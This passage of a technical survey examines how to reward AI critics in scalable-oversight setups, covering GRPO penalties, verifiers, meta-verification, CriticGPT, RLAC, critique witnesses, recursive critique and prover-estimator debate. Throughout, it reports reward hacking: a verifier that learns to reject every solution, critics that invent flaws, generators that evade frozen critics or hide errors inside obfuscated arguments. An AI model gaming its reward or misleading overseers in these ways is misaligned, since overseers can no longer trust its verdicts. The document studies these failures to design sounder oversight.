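GRPO, the training method described earlier, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose the critic responds eight times to the same output, staying silent seven times and objecting once. If the overseer rejects the objection, the rewards are seven zeros and −λ. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the objection scores about −2.6 whatever the value of λ. If the overseer upholds the objection, it scores about +2.6. While objections are this rare, the penalty therefore acts as if λ were 1, even if it is set to 3. A false objection then has a positive expected score whenever f is above 0.5.

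Leaving out the division by the standard deviation solves this. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) left it out in *Critique to Verify* when they trained a *verifier*, a critic that ends each critique of a maths solution with the verdict "True" or "False".

If none of the eight responses objects, they all earn 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A critic that stopped objecting early in training, when its objections were poor or the penalty was too high, would rarely make the valid objections that would now be rewarded.

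In preliminary debates, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, which gave the critic an alternative to objecting when it had found no flaw. The results were similar to or worse than those of training without a critic. This suggests, though only indirectly, that such an alternative is not enough by itself.

Yang and colleagues had more success with allowing silence, though for a system that answers questions rather than a critic. They scored the system +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the reward above with λ at 1. The system abstained when the verifier approved the chosen answer in fewer than 20% of its critiques. On a scale from −100 to 100, the smaller of their two systems scored 32.7, compared with 11.4 for one that always gave its most common answer. The larger scored 31.3, compared with 23.6. They used this score only for evaluation, so the result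 shows that a system can use critiques to decide when to stay silent, but not that a critic would learn to stay silent from such a reward.

### Two critics trained on known answers

If the developer knows the right answers, the critic's reward doesn't have to depend on the overseer's opinion. Kenton and colleagues tried this in a side experiment to find out how good their critic could become. They kept the generator fixed and trained two versions of the critic. They rewarded one, "B-judge", for supporting correct answers and criticising wrong ones, and the other, "B-convince", when the overseer reached the right verdict.

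B-judge learned to classify new solutions reasonably well, so the model it started from could evidently learn to recognise correct ones. In the main experiment, a critic that started from the same model rarely conceded by the end of training. It attacked correct solutions because the reward favoured attacking, so a better reward could in principle remove many of those false objections.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that B-convince, the critic mentioned earlier, may have improved only slowly because its overseer was too noisy or too stubborn, but they leave the cause to future work. A stubborn overseer votes the same way whatever the critic writes, so every critique earns the same reward and the critic learns nothing. A noisy overseer gives different rewards to equally good critiques. Suppose a good critique raises the overseer's chance of voting correctly from 60% to 70%. An average of eight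 votes has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so a poor critique will often outscore a good one. Averaging more votes would reduce the noise but would not change a stubborn overseer's votes, so an experiment with more votes could distinguish the two explanations.

The task may also have been hard because the overseer had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. After accepting that a step was wrong, the overseer might have had to solve the problem itself, which it could do only about two thirds of the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of the advantage of checking over solving. They also warn that the two critics' rewards are not directly comparable because their tasks differed.

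### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward based on known answers discourages false objections to correct outputs, but not false objections to flawed outputs, such as the complaint about the remainder in the buggy averaging function.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that models often give faulty reasons for correct verdicts. The models in the study criticised two responses to a prompt and chose the one they judged better. The researchers considered a critique flawed if it did not match the main points made by human critics. Among correct choices, 26% came with flawed critiques for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. Some of these critiques may have made valid points that the humans missed, but others were plainly false or focused on trivial details.

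The same researchers rarely found correct answers with invalid reasoning when models solved maths problems. A maths problem has many possible answers, so a model is unlikely to guess the right one, whereas a choice between two responses can be guessed correctly half the time. A critic of maths solutions also has only two options, "correct" and "incorrect". Rewarding a critic for the right verdict therefore does less to ensure good reasoning than rewarding a generator for the right answer.

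#### A verifier that rejected everything

Yang and colleagues found that a critic can easily exploit a two-way verdict. Their verifier started from Qwen2.5-Math, which could barely critique and would repeat its instructions or copy out the solution. They first trained it on example critiques. To produce these cheaply, they showed a small model the reference solution and asked it to criticise another solution without mentioning the reference. They kept only the critiques that ended in the right verdict. In samples they checked by hand, 77% to 80% of these critiques were accurate, so at least a fifth contained errors despite reaching the right verdict.

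They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. About 75% of the solutions in the training data were wrong, and the verifier soon began calling nearly everything "False", which earned a reward about three times out of four without reading the solution. Answering "True" would have earned more only when the verifier had evidence strong enough to overcome three-to-one odds against the solution, and a verifier seldom has such evidence early in training.

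Yang and colleagues solved the problem by sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so that always answering "False" earned only half the available reward. Tripling the reward for correct verdicts on correct solutions would have much the same effect. Balancing the data therefore indirectly penalizes the critic for rejecting good work. The balance also has to be maintained, because if the generator trains alongside the critic and improves, the share of correct solutions will rise and a critic that approves everything will start to do well.

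#### A reward model that raised too many objections

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tried to make up for the weakness of verdicts by also rewarding critiques that resembled human ones. As described earlier, rewarding recall led the model to write far too many critiques. This was another reward with λ at 0, since it did not penalize false objections.

The researchers replaced recall with the F1 score. A model that chose the better response earned the basic reward, plus a bonus if its critique's F1 score exceeded 0.5. A model could still earn the full bonus while making false objections. If the human critic made two points, a model that made both and added three false ones would score 4/7, or about 0.57. With a fourth false objection, the score would fall to exactly 0.5 and the model would lose the bonus.

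The critiques eventually became repetitive, so the researchers told the model that computed the similarity to check for duplicate critiques first. They also gave no bonus when the choice was wrong. With these changes, the bonus raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks, for example from 71.3% to 73.8% on HelpSteer3, the dataset that supplied the human critiques.

### Rewarding the critic for a better revision

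A developer can also reward the critic for useful objections. The generator answers, the critic responds, the generator revises, and the critic's reward depends on whether the revision is correct. A vague complaint should then earn less than an objection that identifies the flaw.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried three such rewards on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. They kept the generator fixed and trained a 3-billion-parameter critic. The first reward was 1 if the revised answer was correct. The second was the improvement over the original answer. The third gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer, but only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right.

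The first two rewards made the critic too conservative, so it protected correct answers but did little to fix wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but also made more correct ones wrong.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that an objection leads the generator to repair a wrong answer half the time and always to ruin a right one, and that approval leaves the answer unchanged. The critic then does best to object only when the answer's chance of being right is below a certain threshold:

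| Reward | Wrong to right | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct revision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Improvement | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 33% |
| Extra weight on repairs | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| ReCrit's weights | 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.1 | 26% |

The first two rewards have the same threshold because they differ only by the score of the original answer, which the critic cannot change. Under the third reward, the critic should object even to an answer it rates 70% likely to be right. The generator's reaction to objections affects the thresholds but not their order.

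Xi and colleagues' complementary explanation is that all three rewards depend on what the generator does next, so they train the critic to be helpful without directly training it to tell right answers from wrong ones. As the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, it got worse at judging the other.

#### Training in two stages

Xi and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward only when its verdict matched the known answer, as B-judge did. In the second, it earned a reward for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict. A further term discouraged it from drifting far from the first-stage model.

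On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the generator was right 36.9% of the time without a critic, 46.1% with the best critic trained on revisions alone, and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The critic's verdicts improved much more, from 69.3% correct to 82.8%.

The verdict reward seems to matter more than the order of the stages. When Xi and colleagues skipped the first stage and kept the verdict reward in the second, the critic's verdicts were still 79.7% correct and the generator's accuracy was 47.6%. The large gain in verdict accuracy produced a fairly small gain in the accuracy of revised answers, which suggests that helping to fix a wrong answer takes more than recognising it.

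#### ReCrit and the generator's side

*ReCrit* applies a similar idea to the model that receives the criticism. In these experiments, the critic's messages are randomly chosen stock phrases that challenge the answer, ask for verification or express support. They contain no information about the question, so the model has to rely on its own reasoning to decide whether to change its answer.

The weights in the table penalise abandoning a right answer as strongly as they reward fixing a wrong one. They give a smaller reward for keeping a right answer and a slight penalty for staying wrong. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, a model with 9 billion parameters changed 3.9% of its answers from wrong to right after criticism and 3.7% from right to wrong, so the two almost cancelled out. Distinguishing the four cases and tuning their weights raised the first figure to 7.3% and lowered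 the second to 2.2%. Focusing training on the response to criticism improved them further, to 8.1% and 1.7%.

The complete system also included a separate module that settled the final answer. It raised the rate of corrections to 13.5%, but it also raised the rate of right answers changed to wrong ones to 4.6%, compared with 2.7% for the original model. Overall accuracy was still higher. Raising the small penalty for staying wrong from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced corrections and made the model more likely to give up right answers.

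Such training could make a generator less likely to give in to false objections, at least when the objections are generic. A trained critic would be a harder test because it would tailor its objections to the answer.

#### Filtering critiques twice

A successful revision does not prove that the objection was valid. An invalid objection about the remainder may still lead the generator to recheck the averaging function and fix its handling of the empty list. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique met a rubric (written grading criteria) for relevance and usefulness.

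The first filter does not require the original answer to be wrong, so a correct answer that survives a pointless objection passes it. Only the second filter, the rubric, can exclude such cases, and whoever applies it has to recognise when a plausible objection is false.

The critic was weaker than the generator and earned no reward from the filters. Jin and colleagues used the critiques that passed the filters to train the generator to give the same answers without a critique that it would have given with one. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On 121 graduate-level science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training, so choosing when to stop would again require known answers.

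An earlier test on harder science questions, run without training, motivated the filtering. Given four attempts, the generator answered 74.8% of the questions correctly at least once on its own, and 77.3% with a weak critic's help. When Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the figure fell to 68.2%. On IFEval, however, the generator did better with even such critiques than with none, perhaps because any prompt to reread the instructions helped.

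### Why train a critic if the answers are known?

Kenton and colleagues object that a developer who has the right answers can train the generator on them directly. In their maths experiment, direct training produced a better generator than debate did.

One reply is that the answers may be available during training but not when people use the system. Yang and colleagues provide the fairest test, because they had already trained their generator directly on known answers. The generator wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the verifier wrote 16 critiques of each solution. Weighting each solution by its share of favourable critiques gave an accuracy of 58.2% with the smaller model and 63.0% with the larger, compared with 55.7% and 61.8% for choosing the most common answer. The verifier had therefore learned something from the known answers that the generator had not, although the gain was small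 for 256 critiques per problem. Xi and colleagues' results cannot settle this point, because their generator learned from worked examples and never trained directly on the answer key with reinforcement learning.

For scalable oversight, the more important hope is that a critic trained where answers are known will remain honest and useful where they are not. Xi and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of problems not used in training. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, a critic with 7 billion parameters raised the generator's accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7%. On TheoremQA, which requires university-level theorems, it raised accuracy only from 19.4% to 21.4%, barely ahead of the 21.1% reached with a critic trained on revisions alone. Both sets are still maths, so they are close to the training data. Xi and colleagues also ran an experiment on news summaries, where both supervision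 and measuring success are harder because no simple rule can mark a summary as right or wrong.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* covers tasks further from maths. The researchers had human critiques for about 36,000 of their 164,000 training comparisons. They trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and used its predictions to reward critiques on the remaining comparisons. They had to keep updating this model because its accuracy declined as the critic's style changed.

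This bonus helped on benchmarks of creative writing, code and maths. But on one that covers fiction, poetry and business documents, it raised accuracy only from 53.3% to 55.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Every training comparison also included a label showing which response was better. The researchers caution that the method may not transfer to fully open-ended tasks, and *ReCrit* likewise covers only questions with definite answers.

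Kenton and colleagues consider transfer to tasks without known answers the most critical open question about debate. Their results are somewhat concerning because the ability to convince the overseer carried over to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them. A critic could therefore remain persuasive on a new subject while becoming less accurate.

A more direct test would train a critic on maths and then use it in another field, such as biology, on questions whose answers the researchers know but keep out of training. The researchers would need to count the critic's objections to correct answers as well as measure the generator's accuracy after revision. A generator that ignores false objections can be accurate even when the critic makes many of them, but an overseer that trusts the same critic would reject good work.

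## Rewards that check the objection itself

A developer can use known answers to check a critic's verdict but not its reasons, so a critic can still earn the full reward for a false objection to a flawed output. The developer can prevent this by rewarding an objection only if the flaw it names exists. But someone has to check the objection, so the method works only where a named flaw is easier to check than to find.

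### Meta-verification

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek met this problem when it trained a critic of mathematical proofs. Many theorems have no numerical answer to compare with a key, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists the issues it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. If s is the mathematician's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earned

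R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The researchers multiplied this by a format reward, which was 1 if the response contained an evaluation and a score in the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward ignored the content of the issues. Shao and colleagues saw that the verifier could earn full marks on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. They therefore added *meta-verification*, a second check that asks whether the issues exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses in this way, and the researchers used the grades to train a meta-verifier. Its quality score, R_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward:

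R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

With a meta-verifier that never makes a mistake, the rewards change as follows:

| Proof | Verifier's analysis | Reward before | Reward after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fatally flawed | Names the real flaw, scores 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatally flawed | Invents a flaw, scores 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | Invents a minor flaw, scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct | Finds no flaw, scores 1 | 1 | 1 |

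If the researchers had averaged R_score and R_meta instead of multiplying them, the verifier would still have earned 0.5 for the invented flaw in the second row. The score reward is also needed, because the meta-verifier mainly examines the issues the verifier named and could easily overlook one the verifier missed.

On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. This would be expected if the verifier had been reaching many of its verdicts for bad reasons and then learned better ones. But the meta-verifier that measured this quality also supplied the reward, so part of the gain may come from analyses that it wrongly rated highly. Mathematicians could settle this by grading analyses from before and after the change.

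The final system's results are some indirect evidence that the issues were real. For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each and revised the best proofs using analyses that reported issues. Mathematicians judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. If most of the reported issues had been imaginary, the revisions would probably have done more harm than good.

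Shao and colleagues also made the generator criticise its own proofs, because it tended to declare them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the generator's reward. The other 24% depended on the self-criticism, which had to pass meta-verification and predict the verifier's score. If the verifier notices a fatal flaw, the generator earns 0.24 for reporting it and 0 for calling the proof perfect. If the verifier misses the flaw, the generator earns at most 0.76 for reporting it and 1 for calling the proof perfect. Assuming the self-criticism passes meta-verification either way, calling the proof perfect has the higher expected reward when the verifier misses the flaw more than half the time.

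#### Labelling without mathematicians

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and mathematicians took longer to score its proofs. The researchers gradually replaced them with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports issues m times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
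4. If no analysis reports a valid issue, the proof receives 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

A hypothetical example shows why the meta-verifier is needed. Suppose 10% of analyses of a correct proof contain a false objection, always with the same score. Among 64 analyses, at least one false objection is almost certain, so a procedure that accepted every objection would label nearly all correct proofs as flawed. Suppose also that a single meta-assessment accepts a false objection 20% of the time. A majority of five then accepts it about 6% of the time, and the chance that any false objection is accepted across the 64 analyses drops to 31%. If the procedure requires two analyses with accepted objections before labeling a proof as flawed, the chance of a wrong label drops to about 5%.

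The calculation treats errors as independent. If the meta-verifier consistently makes the same error about some step, it may accept the same false objection in all five assessments, and the verifier may raise that objection in many of its 64 analyses. The procedure nevertheless replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

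### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI had earlier made objections easier to check by planting flaws for its critic to find. The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

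The programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the planted bug, how comprehensive it was, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT trained on its predictions. Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. Raters can use the description to check whether a critique found the known bug, but they still have to work out whether any other bug it mentions is real.

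Programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, but it invented bugs and nitpicked much more often. A critique that made more claims was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Similarly, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

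McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the model. They generated 28 critiques of each program and selected the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which found more bugs but included more spurious claims. The researchers did not know which balance would train the best generator, because testing each setting would have required a separate training run. A longer critique raises J only if the overseer can dismiss most of the invented bugs.

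When human reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and were free to delete, edit or add to them, they often deleted some. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own. At a given level of comprehensiveness, teams of reviewers and CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, so the result may not carry over to an overseer that knows much less than the generator.

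In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless, most of which involved no code. When it reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers to a similar degree. This suggests that CriticGPT found problems people had missed, but that about three quarters of its reports were false, irrelevant or too minor to change the rating much.

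### Letting a test decide

No overseer's opinion is needed if the critic has to make a claim that a test or a reference work can settle. In RLAC (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), the critic names one likely error in the generator's output and an external validator checks it. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

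Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, write R(a, c) for the result of checking output a against requirement c, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The generator learns to maximise

min over c of R(a, c)

This is the same goal as in the Google DeepMind debate, except that the result of a check replaces the overseer's share of votes. The game is still constant-sum, and the critic still gains nothing by conceding, but a persuasive false objection now earns no reward.

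The researchers tested RLAC on short biographies. The critic picked out a suspicious fact, and a tool called FactScore confirmed that the fact appeared in the biography and checked it against Wikipedia. A critic that invented a quotation, as Google DeepMind's critic sometimes did, would have earned nothing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact instead raised it to 86.7% and required about 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for RLAC.

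On programming problems, the critic proposed test cases. The generator's average score over several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2, slightly above the 52.3 of a generator trained on the dataset's own tests. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the other method, partly because RLAC used only 2,000 of the roughly 22,000 problems.

#### Many false objections, little harm

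The critic trained with RLAC remained unreliable. Late in training on biographies, about 60% of the facts it questioned were correct. It had to question something in every biography, even one without errors, and the validator dismissed its false objections before they could affect the generator's reward. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's results with random ones, the generator ended up slightly less accurate than before training. The protection against false objections therefore came from the validator, and a developer who later used the critic without a validator would lose that protection.

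The critic still had to keep learning. In one experiment, the researchers froze it while the generator trained, and soon only about 19% of the facts it questioned were wrong. That was hardly better than picking facts at random, since roughly 18% of the facts in the generator's test biographies were wrong by the end. When the critic trained alongside the generator, about 40% of the facts it questioned were wrong, although the generator's error rate was much the same. The comparison is rough because the critics' figures come from training and the generator's error rates from the test.

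The generator also made fewer claims when it was trained against the frozen critic. It wrote about 18 correct facts per biography, compared with 20 before training and 22 with the critic that kept learning. Because it made fewer errors too, its share of correct facts was the highest of all, at 82.5% compared with 81.7%, so that measure alone would favor the frozen critic.

These results agree with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose generator needed a critic that trained alongside it. The generator on the programming tasks also learned to evade a frozen critic, and the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42% to 34% in three rounds.

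### Witnesses that an overseer can check

Many objections cannot be settled by looking up a fact or running a program. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a critic should at least supply a *witness*, a piece of evidence that establishes the error and that an overseer can check by reading only a small part of the output. Counterexamples to lemmas and inputs that crash programs are witnesses. For the averaging function, the empty list would be a witness. The objection about remainders has no valid witness, because running the function refutes it.

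They used witnesses to compare models, without training them. One model wrote a mathematical question and its own answer. The other models tried to refute that answer or show that the question was badly posed. If none could, they tried to answer the question themselves, and the model that wrote it could criticise their answers. An answer counted as correct if it survived criticism. The researchers call this *critique-resilient correctness*. It depends on the critics as well as the answer, since a stronger critic may later find an error that the others missed.

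Under the rules of Marro and colleagues, a critic could also win by showing that an answer left out a major justification or did not define a symbol, because an answer that nobody can check does not count as correct. Complaints about skipped steps were irrelevant in the Google DeepMind experiment but can be valid under these rules, since relevance depends on what the developer has asked for.

The experiment covered eight models and 2,464 question-answer pairs. A panel of models ruled on each disputed objection, and people with at least a master's degree in mathematics or computer science decided the cases where the panel was not unanimous. The researchers then let each model judge the disputes alone. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions, usually agreed with the human verdicts, and the models' rankings hardly changed.

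This is encouraging for weak overseers, but nobody had trained these critics to win. Marro and colleagues define a verifier as someone who never upholds an invalid witness, and their guarantee that a refuted answer is wrong depends on this. Training would reward a critic for finding invalid witnesses that GPT-3.5 accepts, such as a counterexample that violates one of the lemma's conditions. Rankings can also stay stable despite many individual mistakes, provided that the mistakes do not favour particular models.

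The researchers measured missed errors by looking for surviving answers that contradicted each other. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so the critics must have missed an error. The researchers found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the strongest models. These rates understate the missed errors because two models can make the same mistake.

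### Is a critique easier to judge than to write?

Meta-verification and witnesses both rest on the assumption that judging an objection is easier than finding a flaw. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest that critiquing a critique is easier still, and that overseers could therefore move to higher levels of critique until the task is one they can manage.

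In one test, 32 graduates answered multiple-choice questions. Some answered directly. Others critiqued two earlier answers and their explanations, then gave their own answer. A third group saw two answers and two critiques. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. Each task took about 15 minutes.

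Most of this improvement comes from the extra work that each level builds on. A critique of critiques requires two answers, two critiques and the final judgment, which is five people's work. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues also took majority votes among five direct answers, or among three critiques, which require a similar total effort:

| Questions | Five direct answers | Three critiques | One critique of critiques |
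| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service examination | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Moving from answers to critiques usually helped. Moving further, to critiques of critiques, improved on a vote among critiques by an average of 1.6 percentage points, or one question in each set of 64. Only in mathematics was the gain over both votes more than a few points.

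The results were less consistent when people judged the work of a stronger model. On harder mathematics, the participants answered 44% of questions correctly on their own, and Qwen2.5-72B answered 63% correctly. People who criticised the model's answers reached 69%, and those who judged its critiques reached 70%, but accuracy dropped to 66% at the next level. In an English test, people who judged the same model's critiques were slightly less accurate than the critiques themselves.

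Models gained little from the extra levels of critique. Qwen2.5-14B gave the correct answer 55.5% of the time when it saw one correct and one wrong answer, and 55.7% of the time when it saw two critiques that disagreed. When both inputs were wrong, it was right less than 2% of the time, so it mostly repeated what they agreed on. These are older models that had not been trained for the task. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had better results, finding that models needed fewer examples to learn meta-verification than to learn to find flaws.

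None of the critics in Wen and colleagues' experiments had an incentive to mislead. An honest critique saves the next reader work by pointing to the step that needs checking, but a critique written to win may direct the reader away from that step. The experiments therefore support the claim that good critiques make an overseer's task easier, but they do not test whether an overseer can judge a critique designed to deceive.

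### Flaws that nobody can locate

All these methods reward a critic for naming a specific flaw, but a critic may know that an output is wrong without being able to find the error. When OpenAI researchers staged debates between people about physics problems, they at first accepted an argument if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues noticed in *Writeup* that a dishonest debater could exploit this rule by making a very large argument with a small error somewhere in it.

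In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, named this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published its factors. In a slightly tidied version of the example, a generator claims that the number is prime and offers two statements:

- It has no prime factor below some number X.
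- It has no prime factor between X and its own square root.

Together the statements would prove the claim, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The critic knows that one of the statements is false but not which. If it could always tell, it could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this case to cause trouble, because an overseer might learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They are concerned because people found similar arguments for ordinary physics problems.

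They describe a recipe for such arguments. The generator picks a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, a wrong answer rests on false claims that sound reasonable, and the generator itself may not know which claims are false.

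Spot checks do little to show whether a long argument contains an error. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the overseer checks 50 at random. There is a 95% chance that all 50 are correct. An overseer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the argument contained such an error would still think the chance was about 49% after finding no error in those 50 steps.

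Honest arguments can look much the same. In the physics debates, one honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims can be only 74% sure that all of them are true. An expert may know the answer through concepts that a layperson lacks, and translating those concepts into small steps makes the argument long and fragile.

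A developer must therefore decide whether to reward the objection "there is an error somewhere, but I cannot find it". Rewarding it lets the critic use it against every long argument, including correct ones, but giving it no reward lets a generator win with an obfuscated argument. RLAC and the witness requirement give it no reward, so they stop some false objections but also ignore some true ones.

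The generator could write out every step in full to answer any objection in advance. *Doubly-efficient debate*, an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, works this way. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the steps that a human can judge may be far too long to produce, even when a model can do the underlying computation quickly.

### Prover-estimator debate

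*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different game. The generator, called the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, only estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches a question a human can answer.

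This shifts the burden of finding the error to the prover, so the estimator wins if neither player can locate it. In the RSA example, the estimator could give each statement a probability of 50%. The conclusion is then no longer convincing, because it needs both statements to be true. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the probabilities was wrong in a particular direction, which it cannot do because it does not know where the factor is either.

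The estimator could also try to reject good work by giving true claims low probabilities, which are false objections in numerical form. The prover can challenge estimates that are clearly too low, but not those that are only slightly too low. Suppose a correct argument needs 1,000 independent steps, each with a probability of 99.99%. The whole argument then has a probability of about 90%. If the estimator gives each step 99.9% instead, the figure drops to about 37%, although nobody could easily show that any single estimate was wrong.

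For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main one. An argument with several independent lines of support is more stable. If a conclusion holds whenever two out of three independent tests give the right result, and each test is 90% reliable, the conclusion is 97% likely. Lowering each test's reliability to 85% reduces this only to 94%. In code review, the generator could make its argument more stable by providing enough tests that the case for the program's correctness does not depend on any one of them.

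The researchers prove two results under their assumptions:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover can win if it has a stable way to break the problem into smaller ones that it can solve.
- *Soundness*: an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation than the prover, even if the argument is unstable.

The protocol therefore rejects correct but unstable arguments along with obfuscated ones, because it cannot distinguish them. In training, this would push a generator towards arguments with more independent support where it can find them. Where no stable argument exists, correct work would receive no reward. Elasky and colleagues would regard this as the less harmful error, but Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check, so the harm could still be large.

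The original proof, which defined stability by how likely each smaller claim is given the others, contained a mistake. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each claim instead. The theorem also proves only that a good estimator exists once the prover's strategy is fixed, not that reinforcement learning would find one while both players are changing. The researchers report no training experiments.

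The proof also assumes that the human answers the final, simple questions correctly. If people predictably misjudge certain kinds of question, the prover could steer the debate towards them, because it chooses which probabilities to dispute.

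## A word game in which a false objection cannot succeed

In April 2025, Yoav Tzfati and a co-author who posts as Juan V published a small experiment, *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, on the forum LessWrong. Their overseer is a short computer program, so they could ensure that it answered simple questions correctly. A generator gives clues in a version of the word game CodeNames, and a critic objects to them. As long as the overseer compares words correctly, the critic cannot get a correct claim rejected.

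### The game

In the party game, a player who knows which words on the board belong to the team gives a one-word clue, and teammates use it to guess the words. The experiment keeps only the first clue. The board has six good words and four bad ones. The generator, a language model, writes the clue. The guesser is an embedding model, which turns each word into a list of numbers so that words with related meanings get similar lists. It picks words from most to least similar to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The *true score* is the number of good words it picks before stopping.

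If s(w) is the similarity of word w to the clue, the true score is the number of good words g for which

s(g) > max over bad words b of s(b)

Only the bad word most similar to the clue affects the score. An invented board for the clue "ocean" shows how this works:

| Good word | Similarity | Bad word | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wave | 0.71 | beach | 0.53 |
| ship | 0.64 | desert | 0.35 |
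| fish | 0.58 | train | 0.20 |
| salt | 0.49 | piano | 0.12 |
| blue | 0.41 | | |
| glass | 0.22 | | |

The guesser picks wave, ship and fish, then picks beach and stops, so the true score is 3.

### Three overseers and three protocols

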